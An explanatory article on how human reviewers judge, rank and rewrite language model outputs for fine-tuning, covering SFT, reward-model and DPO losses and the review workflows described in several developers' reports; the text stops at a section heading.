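# Human Review and Correction of Language Model Outputs During Fine-Tuning

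## What human reviewers do when a language model is fine-tuned

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3, which is Llama 3.1 after further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

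Fine-tuning is further training of a language model, and people supply part of the material for it. They read the model's answers, approve or reject them, compare them with others, note problems and sometimes write better ones. The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and the completion is the text it produces in reply. A reviewer is a person who judges, comments on or rewrites completions for training, though developers and data companies also use the terms labeler, annotator, rater, evaluator and AI trainer.

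Human reviewers are no longer the only source of fine-tuning data. According to Lambert's book (November 2026 version), large sets of model-written answers now work best for most supervised training, and a program can often check mathematical results without a person. Other models also supply preference judgements. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their preference data comes from people.

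### From a judgement to a change in the model

A reviewer might see the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" with two completions. Answer A attributes leap years to the slowing of the Earth's rotation, which is the reason for leap seconds. Answer B explains that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, so the calendar gains a day every four years. The reviewer prefers B but notices that it omits an exception (1900 was not a leap year). The reviewer rewrites it as B2, adding that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, and comments, "A confuses leap years with leap seconds. B omits the century rule."

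B2 is the easiest of these to use. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce an approved or human-written answer token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns with its current parameters $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

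A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so most of the change comes from the parts of B2 that the model was unlikely to write. The first training on raw text uses the same formula, but Lambert explains that during fine-tuning developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than to predict questions.

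This loss does not use A. To use the comparison as well, developers store a preference pair, which consists of two completions for one prompt and a record of which one the reviewer judged better. The better completion is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected", which here means only that the reviewer ranked it second.

A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a completion. Fitting it requires some rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

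$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's actual choice:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that the reviewer prefers B. Since the reviewer chose B, the loss is 0.37. If the reviewer had chosen A, the loss would have been 1.17 and the correction to the scores would have been larger.

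Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability. A score has no meaning on its own, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, not as an absolute measure of quality. The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single hidden scale of quality, which is a strong assumption if two reviewers want different things from an answer.

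In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes fresh completions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring completions become more likely. The quantity to maximise is, on average over completions,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text that resembles what reviewers have judged.

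OpenAI made this sequence the standard recipe with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts with example answers from reviewers for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts with reviewers' rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the reviewers' judgements influenced the language model only through the reward model.

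Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective, whose best solution has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each completion, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the score gives a sum of two terms. The first is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio: the best model's probability for the completion, divided by the reference model's. The last is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the rescaling factor, which depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels, and the loss on a pair becomes

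$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

The developer can now train the language model directly on the reviewer's pairs. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of B by 5 and lowered that of A by 3, the bracketed term is 0.8, so the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, as before.

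They would also be 0.69 and 0.37 if the log-probability of B had fallen by 1 and that of A by 9. Lambert notes that DPO does tend to lower the probability of both completions, the rejected one by more, and that nobody knows exactly how much this matters in practice. Training on a preference pair therefore raises B's probability relative to A's but may not make B more likely, which is a reason to use B2 as a supervised example too.

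### What each action leaves behind

When reviewers approve or reject completions, the simplest way to use their decisions is to run supervised fine-tuning on the approved completions and drop the rest. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, lists several systems whose developers did this. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, learned from human demonstrations and from model outputs that received the highest possible rating. However, the rejected completions may contain useful information about what to avoid, and some methods use them too. One trains an extra part of the model on both approved and rejected completions to steer it away from undesirable text. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, so it doesn't need pairs of completions to compare.

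Reviewers can rate a completion with a number on a scale. InstructGPT's reviewers rated each completion's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. Developers can train a model to predict the rating, or they can convert ratings into pairs, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, which matches the highest-rated completion for a prompt with a lower-rated one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, while tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information. They had reviewers pick the best of four completions instead.

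Comparing two outputs is now the most common way to collect preferences. The reviewer may choose with two buttons or on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had no midpoint, so reviewers had to choose. Anthropic reduced those eight points to a win or loss before training its reward model, so the training did not use the recorded strength of each preference.

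Ranking several completions at once saves reading time because the reviewer has to understand the prompt only once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reviewers ranked between four and nine completions at a time. A ranking of $K$ completions contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four completions and 36 for nine. Shuffling all the pairs together as if they were independent caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass over the data, meaning that it fitted the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

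Comments are harder to use in training because neither the supervised loss nor the pairwise loss includes a term for them. *Bridging the Gap* describes several ways to use them: train the model to predict the comment, put the comment in the prompt while training on the answer, or have a model revise its completion using the comment and then fine-tune on the revision. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that asking reviewers for a problem or a correction, rather than a verdict, might reduce disagreement and make their work easier to check. Two people who disagree about a completion's worst fault may still agree that each has named a real fault.

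A rewrite yields the most records for a single action. For the leap-year prompt, the reviewer's few minutes of work leave the following:

| Record | Content | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised example | The prompt with B2 as its answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference pair | B over A | Reward model or DPO |
| Preference pair | B2 over B | Reward model or DPO |
| Preference pair | B2 over A | Reward model or DPO |
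| Comment | A confuses leap years with leap seconds; B omits the century rule | Predicting comments, guiding a revision, or informing the people who check the work |

The reviewer directly made only one of these comparisons, B over A. The pair B2 over B rests on the assumption that the edit improved the answer, and B2 over A follows from the other two pairs. If the edit introduced an error, three of the five records would be wrong. The three pairs are also not independent evidence, and the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model suggests keeping them together in training. Meta's Llama 3 team used this kind of editing step.

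If the reviewer rejects both A and B and does nothing else, supervised fine-tuning on approved completions gets no example from the prompt. Two rejections don't rank the answers, so they don't produce a preference pair either, and only a method that accepts single thumbs-down marks can use them. If the instructions still require a choice, the pair B over A goes into the data even though neither answer was good enough. That pair can still be useful, because "chosen" means only better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that models can learn from a well-labelled pair in which both answers are wrong. The reviewer could also write a new answer C, which gives one supervised example and two pairs, C over A and C over B.

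InstructGPT's reviewers had instructions to skip a prompt, without judging any of its completions, when the task was very unclear.

### Who does the work, and what happens when it comes back

Below, "reviewer" means the person who does the first pass, and "auditor" means the person who checks it. In labelling software, the person who does the first pass is generally called an annotator or labeler, and the person who checks it is called a reviewer.

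The auditor is usually more experienced and costs more. *Human + AI* (2025), by Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues at the data company Centific, puts the usual staffing at two or three reviewers per auditor, depending on how hard the task is. People wrote prompts in that project, but the arrangement is the same for judging answers. The paper also describes an adjudicator, who steps in when people, usually two, have done the same task separately and their answers differ too much. The adjudicator picks the correct answer and makes small repairs if necessary. In the labelling tool Labelbox, the auditor can do this job. When several people have labelled one item, the auditor either picks a winner or rejects all the labels, according to Labelbox's *how to customize your annotation review process*.

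Project leads assign tasks and auditors, decide what happens when work is rejected, and can suspend someone whose work is poor or looks automated. The researchers at the AI developer write the instructions and use the results. For InstructGPT, the reviewers were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers gave candidates a screening test, trained those who passed, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

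Outside vendors such as Scale AI recruit and schedule the reviewers, and often act as intermediaries between them and the researchers. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about half a million dollars, with data delivered weekly for six weeks. The early weeks are spent largely on agreeing what the instructions mean, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the data from those weeks.

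Suppose the reviewer's B2 had stated that century years are never leap years, which is false because 2000 was one. The auditor opens the task. HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, the manual for a widely sold labelling tool, describes three buttons for this step: accept, fix and accept, and reject.

If the auditor corrects the sentence and accepts it, the corrected version is kept. The software also compares the two versions, and HumanSignal's *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments* explains that their agreement counts towards the original worker's performance score. If the auditor rejects the sentence, the project's settings determine whether the task stops there, returns to the original worker, or goes to someone else. If it goes to someone else, the original worker can no longer change it. A returned task re-enters the queue for checking once the worker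 resubmits it, so it may be checked more than once. Label Studio's record of each check can include whether the work was accepted or rejected, a comment, and an instruction to remove, requeue or redistribute the task.

Systems differ in who reworks a rejected task. At Centific, it returns to the common pool for another person to pick up. Labelbox's *Workflows* describes a default path from labeling to review to "done", with rejected items sent to rework. The project lead can have the rework go to the original labeler, and a log keeps the full history of each item. The original labeler can learn from the mistake if the work comes back to them, while reassigning it gets a second person's view but sends the explanation to someone who didn't make the mistake.

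An auditor who rejects a review is judging the reviewer's work, not the quality of completion A or B, so the rejection should never be used in training as evidence that either completion was bad. Projects also check reviewers' work by mixing in gold items, whose answers they already know, and by measuring how often reviewers agree with one another.

### Offline, online and batched collection

Developers also have to decide when to collect labels. In offline collection, they gather all the preference data before training on it. The original form of DPO works this way, using a fixed set of pairs. In online collection, reviewers keep labelling during training and see completions from the current model. In batched collection, developers gather a set of labels, check it, train on it, and then gather the next set using the improved model's completions. The terms vary a little between sources. *Statistical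 and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts any scheme that adds preference data adaptively as online, which would include batched collection.

The reason to collect new labels during training is that the model changes. A reward model trained only on pairs from the starting model must later score text unlike its training data, so its scores become less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues tested this in 2019 on GPT-2, a small model by later standards. In their online runs, they fitted the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during training, which paused whenever the reviewers fell behind.

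With 5,000 labels, online collection made no difference on simple tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, reviewers preferred the online model's output to the offline model's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. The researchers cautioned that training runs vary considerably and that the online model's lead on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise.

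Ziegler and colleagues decided against online collection, in which labels are gathered during training, for their next projects. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so a bug in any of them stopped everything. Quality control suffered most, because some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale AI identified that worker. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after training had finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches as a middle ground, because someone can check each batch before it is used.

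The commercial practice Lambert describes is close to that recommendation. Vendors deliver data every week, and buyers want the completions to come from a recent version of their own model. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such stages. Buyers hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. A team new to the work may see no improvement by then, and it must still collect labels for the remaining weeks on completions from a model it has little confidence in.

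## Review workflows as developers describe them

Developers often publish a technical report when they release a language model, and some of these reports describe the review work in enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the workflow. The reports are first-hand accounts, but developers choose what to include, and outsiders can rarely inspect the labels.

### InstructGPT: writing and ranking as separate tasks

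*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes in an appendix how OpenAI tested contractors before letting them label data for InstructGPT. Candidates marked which texts in a set were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several completions for a prompt. The researchers compared both the marks and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to prompts that called for tact, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this information to choose a team that covered many topics and groups.

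The screening test's cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on the marks and the rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice. The test favoured people who already judged as the researchers did, because the researchers' own opinions were the standard. There is no sign that it made the reviewers more consistent with one another. Those who passed agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a test agreed on 77.3%.

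The earliest prompts also came from the reviewers, because customers of the older GPT-3 models seldom typed instructions. Later prompts came mostly from people trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's test page, with at most 200 prompts from any one user. The training sets ended up with very different mixtures:

| Training stage | Prompts from reviewers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
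| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The figure of 11,295 somewhat overstates how much the reviewers wrote. They often wrote one general instruction with a handful of worked examples, and the researchers made several training items from it by drawing different sets of examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the reviewers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

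OpenAI encouraged reviewers ranking completions for the reward model to record a tie when two seemed about equally good. Ranking and writing were separate tasks, so reviewers did not correct the best completion after ranking a set, even when all of them were poor.

While collecting training data, OpenAI told reviewers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them the reverse. A helpful answer with a false statement could therefore win a training comparison but lose the same comparison in the evaluation.

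Other developers supervised their reviewers differently at the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's early paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, in which the researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers banned a few people whose work was very poor but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return on their spending as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. DeepMind instead asked its reviewers whether a completion broke particular rules, such as one against threatening statements.

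### Llama 3 and Baichuan: repairing the best answer

By 2024, Meta had joined judging and correcting in a single task. For Llama 3 the work went as follows:

1. After each round of training, Meta gave reviewers access to several models with different data and training methods. One might be stronger at code, for example.
2. A reviewer held a conversation of several turns. At each turn, two different models answered the same prompt.
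3. The reviewer chose the better answer and graded the preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better.
4. Meta encouraged the reviewer to improve the chosen answer, either by editing the text or by telling the model what was wrong and having it try again.
5. Where the reviewer did this, the record held three completions in order: edited above chosen above rejected.
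6. Meta analysed the quality of the data and gave reviewers systematic feedback. It also revised the prompts, making them harder as the model improved and aiming them at areas where it lagged.

Meta ran six such rounds. The conversations averaged 3.8 turns. Of the comparisons, 82% were in general English and 7% were code.

Meta used the grades from step 3 to select comparisons for training. It kept pairs that reviewers had marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest, including those marked "slightly better". The reward model was trained on preference data from all rounds, while DPO used mainly the latest batches, which contained text closer to what the current model would write. Meta also added the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen completion, at a weight of 0.2, which helps stop DPO from lowering the probability of both answers in a pair.

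Supervised fine-tuning used little human-written text. For each prompt from the review work, the latest model usually generated between 10 and 30 completions, and the reward model selected the best. Meta added synthetic data and small amounts of human-prepared material. A reviewer's edit therefore mattered mainly as the top-ranked response. The reviewer might not have written it, since asking the model to try again also counted as an edit.

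Meta used earlier Llama models to score code examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results got worse because this removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. The team then revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed. A human auditor who rejects anything imperfect could also remove too many hard cases.

The Chinese company Baichuan requires the editing that Meta encouraged. According to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the reviewer must modify the best completion when it falls short of the company's standard. The modified completion goes into both the supervised and the preference data.

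Baichuan uses software to screen prompts before people review them. Three of the company's best models produce five completions, a filter removes near-duplicates, and a language model scores the rest. If the completions all score well, or all score about the same, the team drops the prompt because ranking them would add little. For some mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, the model's score replaces the human one. The remaining prompts go to reviewers who specialise in the relevant type of task.

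A reviewer ranks the completions and gives each one an absolute score for helpfulness, fluency and safety. If a completion contains a factual or logical error, the reviewer highlights the passage and adds a note. If every completion scores low, the prompt goes to the rewriting process. Reviewers sometimes have a language model's critique to refer to while they rewrite. Baichuan uses such critiques to speed up the work.

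The absolute scores also enter the reward model's training. A reward model trained only on comparisons might put a perfect answer barely above a bad one while placing two bad answers far apart. Lin and colleagues therefore added two terms to the usual loss on a pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \alpha\left[(r_w - \hat r_w)^2 + (r_l - \hat r_l)^2\right].$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the model's scores for the preferred and the other completion, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the reviewer's scores on a normalised scale, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the added term. Suppose the reviewer's scores are 0.9 and 0.2. A reward model that outputs 3.0 and 2.3 has the right difference between its scores, so its comparison term is the same as for a model that outputs 0.9 and 0.2. But both of its scores are 2.1 too high, so the bracket equals 8.82 instead of zero. For outside datasets without absolute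 scores, the team set $\alpha$ to zero. Lin and colleagues found the resulting reward model more robust but did not quantify the improvement.

For creative and specialist tasks, Baichuan's team collected good existing texts, such as model essays and popular posts, and had a language model write an instruction that each text could answer. The team did this because it does not expect its reviewers to write everything well.

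### Model reports from 2025 and 2026

Cohere's workflow for Command A, a model for business use, resembles Baichuan's but uses a different rule for when to rewrite. According to *Command A* (2025), a reviewer rates two completions at each turn of a conversation. If the higher-rated completion falls short of the top mark, the reviewer has to improve it. The rewrites become supervised examples, and any two completions with different ratings, including the rewrites, become a preference pair.

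Taken literally, the rule misses prompts for which both completions deserve the lowest mark. The completions are tied, so nobody rewrites either of them and they yield no pair. Baichuan sends such prompts to be rewritten. Cohere may catch some of these cases because it keeps human-written answers for prompts on which its models fail, but any prompt on which the model fails twice seems worth keeping.

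Cohere makes more use of the strength of a preference than Meta did. Its reward model learns from a target probability $p$ where the usual loss assumes a certain win. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. A mild preference that the team recorded as 0.7, say, would pull the scores 0.85 apart. The most trusted pairs have a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a difference of 6.9, and trusted ties have a target of 0.5, which pulls the scores together. About 350,000 pairs of this higher quality form the final stage of the reward model's training, after some 4 million that an ensemble of models had relabelled.

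Cohere checks examples more heavily for tasks where the model uses tools, such as search engines or company databases. Its own trained staff write these examples, and different colleagues review every supervised example several times. For preferences, at least three people vote and the majority decides.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a platform that lets reviewers correct a model in the middle of a task. The reviewer makes a request and watches the model call one tool after another. If a call is wrong, the reviewer goes back and corrects it, and the model continues from there. The platform also restores the databases to their earlier state so that the mistake doesn't affect later steps. The finished record is a tree, with the corrected run as the trunk and the abandoned attempts as branches. The trunk is used for supervised fine-tuning. This method locates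 the error far more precisely than rejecting the final answer would. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar repair, in which the team uses a preliminary model to look for the decisions where failed runs tend to go wrong and generates related cases with corrected actions.

For Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, a panel of judge models first compares the new model's answers with those of Tencent's other models. Human experts then review the complicated comparisons and identify the new model's weaknesses. They write good answers for training batches aimed at those weaknesses, the team fine-tunes the model, and the comparison starts again. Experts also rewrite creative and language tasks and validate the harder logic problems after models have dealt with the standard ones.

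*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports agreement above 93% on the roughly 200,000 human-labelled pairs used for Tencent's reward model. At Apple, graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data. The gap may reflect differences in the data rather than in the quality of the reviewers. Tencent calls its labels "high-confidence", which could mean that it dropped unclear pairs, and Apple found that the disputed prompts were mostly subjective, difficult or obscure.

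Smaller projects give reviewers other options. In *Pragyaan* (2025), reviewers of Indian-language training data check whether a prompt and answer fit their assigned category, such as "easy" or "safe". If they don't, the reviewer can change the category or write a new prompt and answer. When writing one would take too long, the reviewer flags the prompt and the software generates another answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 reviewers choose between two long research reports and must state their main reason. The team uses these reasons only to audit the choices, not for training. Baichuan likewise collects its error notes for quality control and "possible future use", whereas Nvidia built its HelpSteer3 dataset partly around comments that guide an edit.

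The order of the steps matters too. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote or approved answers, which the team paired with model answers that the experts had rejected. The team kept only examples on which the experts agreed well enough. A language model then corrected grammar, formatting and style, so the training text was not word for word what the experts had approved. Such edits can accidentally change the meaning, and a final human review would have to come after them to catch this.

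### Customer support at Airbnb

Airbnb made reviewing part of its support agents' work, whereas in the projects above it is a separate job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts replies for the company's human support agents and retrains on their judgements.

When a customer writes, the system searches Airbnb's policies, guides and past cases, and offers the agent two draft replies. While working to answer the customer, the agent marks which draft is better and by how much, then records whether they will use it and why. They also score how relevant the documents the system found were, and add any information it missed.

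A language model checks the labels against that answer for contradictions, and human experts do the same for a sample. An agent may have preferred draft A and then used B, or rejected a draft for its formatting and sent a reply formatted the same way. Another might advise a customer on cancelling while marking the cancellation policy as irrelevant. Labels that pass a filter are used to retrain the search models and the model that writes the drafts, and the agents then work with the new versions. Each update takes weeks, compared with three months under Airbnb's earlier process, which used spreadsheets and separate labelling sessions.

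The pilot involved 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases. Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. On a scale from 0 to 1, helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 for a model trained on labels from the earlier process. However, the test cases came from the new system, so the comparison favours training data of the same kind.

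Zhao and colleagues also tested the filter, one part of the checking, by training on the same labels with and without it. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. It raised the share of relevant documents found in the top 75 search results from 67.0% to 70.8%, and the score for citing the right sources from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness and correctness barely changed, so the team could discard a third of the writing examples without loss.

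Agents' preferences alone were an incomplete training signal, apparently because agents liked some drafts that they would not have sent. Training on the drafts that agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also required that the agent had used the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137.

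It is less clear why the labels improved. The auditors found that 83% of preference labels fitted the agents' behaviour in the new system, compared with 64% in the old one. For document relevance, the figures were 92% and 44%. In a further experiment with about 2,000 cases, labelling during the conversation rather than after it made almost no difference to preference or relevance labels. It helped only with labels for missing information, which scored 76.5% when immediate and 63.9% when delayed. Most of the gap between the systems must therefore come from something other than timing, perhaps the interface or the people. Preference labels also scored only about 67% in the timing experiment, well below the 83% in the main comparison.

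Airbnb relies on its model auditor because the model's scores correlate with those of human auditors at above 0.90. That correlation appears to be based on averages for each type of label. It shows that the same types of label get worse scores from both, but the model and the human auditors could still differ on which individual labels are wrong.

Agents took a median of one to two minutes per labelling step. The means were much higher, at three and a half to nearly five minutes, because some cases took very long. At 11 cases a day, the four steps add up to about an hour by the medians and nearly three hours by the means. Zhao and colleagues found that the agents stayed about as productive as those who did no labelling, but they warn of fatigue over a longer period.

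### Search at RedNote

The Chinese social platform RedNote has a search feature that answers questions in prose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers separate faults that make an answer unusable from qualities that make one answer preferable to another. Reviewers check for the faults first. Using the user's question and the retrieved documents, they score each candidate answer alone against fixed constraints on factual support, safety and format, then rank the answers side by side.

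Two groups score the answers. The blind group sees only the question and the answer, as a user would. The assisted group also sees the automatic scoring system's reasoning and citations, which helps them find subtle errors but may lead them to trust the system too much. If the groups' scores conflict, senior experts decide and use the case to clarify the standard.

These judgements train the search model only indirectly, through a set of model judges. Developers calibrate the judges on about 40,000 labelled samples, some of them past failures, then use them to score the search model's answers during reinforcement learning on 500,000 unlabelled searches. A new version of the judges must do no worse on a fixed test set and complete a trial run alongside the live system before it goes into use.

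The reward formula keeps the reviewers' two steps apart. If $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the scores for the constraints, each between 0 and 1, and $U$ is a weighted average of the scores for usefulness, the reward is

$$R = U \cdot \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad \delta = 0.01.$$

Because the two parts are multiplied, a useful answer scores lower if it breaks a constraint, by an amount that depends on $m$. Wu and colleagues list nine constraints, and with nine, a complete failure on one and full marks on the rest gives a factor of 0.60. An answer with one invented claim and perfect usefulness would then score 0.60, ahead of a sound answer with a usefulness of 0.55. High usefulness can therefore outweigh a violation of a constraint that they call non-negotiable. Training with the formula still led to fewer unsupported claims than training with a plain weighted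 sum, according to the judges' own scores.

On 2,800 held-out pairs, the calibrated judges agreed with human experts' rankings in about 86% of cases, compared with 71% and 72% for two other kinds of automatic scoring. In a live test, users of the new search model were 2.81% less likely to search again immediately than users of a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Because this comparison measures the whole method, it can't show whether having both a blind and an assisted group was worth the extra labour.

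### The workflows side by side

| Workflow | Who acts | What they may change | Who checks | What enters training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 screened contractors | Nothing in the model's completions; they write separate answers | Researchers, mainly through screening and instructions | Written answers; pairs from rankings |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Reviewers in conversation with two models | The preferred answer, by hand or by prompting | Meta's quality analysis, with feedback to reviewers | Clear preferences, some with an edited answer on top |
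| Baichuan (2024) | Reviewers matched to the task | The best answer, whenever it misses the standard | No separate human check described | Rewrites, rankings and absolute scores |
| Command A (2025) | Reviewers; trained staff for tool use | The better answer, unless tied or top-rated | Several colleagues, for tool-use examples | Rewrites; pairs with unequal ratings |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (2025) | Model judges, then experts | Answers in areas of weakness | Experts, who often settle cases together | Expert answers; about 200,000 labelled pairs |
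| Apple tool use (2025) | Reviewers directing a live run | Any step of the run | No separate human check described | The corrected run |
| Airbnb (2025) | 40 support agents | Their own reply; the list of missing information | A model, and experts on a sample | Preferences, usage and document labels that pass the filter |
| RedNote (2026) | Blind and assisted reviewers | Scores and rankings only | Senior experts, when scores conflict | Judges' scores, after calibration on 40,000 samples |

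### What the reports leave out

The six model reports in the table leave out numbers that a team would need to copy these workflows. They don't give the share of human work that an auditor sent back, or the share of accepted work that later proved wrong. Meta doesn't say what share of its comparisons included an edit. Cohere describes several rounds of review for tool-use data but doesn't report how many problems each round caught, so outsiders can't tell whether the last round was necessary.

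Developers publish counts of rejected samples when the checker is a program. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on fine-tuning the DeepSeek-V4 models, reports the results of automatically cleaning 10,000 samples. One model repaired the samples, and another rejected 826 that the first had accepted. Running the code then eliminated 293 more, leaving 8,881. People review only the samples that the system flags. Developers could also publish these counts for human review, since labelling tools already log every rejection.

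The cost of human review is almost as poorly documented. To compare human and model-made preference data at equal budgets in *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had to estimate the price of human data. They took a 2022 project that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, divided by the number of samples, and settled on $1.30 each. Model-made samples for a similar task cost about one cent. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, model-made data did as well as human data or better in every comparison. On helpfulness, human data overtook it for two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. The 130-to-1 price ratio behind these results depends on that one project and doesn't include the cost of auditors or rewriting.

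*DreamRealm* (2026), a project on questions about images, is an exception. Twelve professional reviewers judged whether an image supported an answer, and other people then checked every group of related images. If a reviewer failed this check, the team had someone else redo all of that reviewer's work. Reviewers got through 500 samples an hour, or about seven seconds per sample. The service charged 0.0568 yuan per sample, or about 28 yuan an hour. These figures help readers judge how closely the reviewers could have looked at each sample, and the large model reports give no comparable figures.

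Developers report tests of the workflow itself least often. A finished model's benchmark scores reflect its size, data and training method together, so they can't show whether Baichuan's compulsory rewriting works better than Meta's optional editing, or whether either is more useful than the extra comparisons reviewers could have made in the same time. Airbnb ran one of the few direct tests, a trial with and without a filter, but that step was mostly automatic.

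*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested human correction of ratings of how human a voice in a spoken dialogue seemed. Three experts rechecked every rating and changed 29.44% of them, by an average of about two points on a five-point scale. Models trained on the corrected ratings became better at telling people from machines. But the experts knew which voices were machines when they made their corrections. That knowledge could have influenced the corrected ratings and so improved the models' test results. A fair test would have withheld this information from the experts.

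## What workers, surveys and leaked guidelines show

Many reviewers sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, so the public mostly gets inside accounts of the projects through leaks, anonymous interviews and surveys. These accounts describe what developers' reports leave out, such as what reviewers see on screen, how auditors look for cheating and what happens to people whose work fails a check. But they come from people who chose to talk, and outsiders can seldom compare them with the labels reviewers produced.

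### Project Lily

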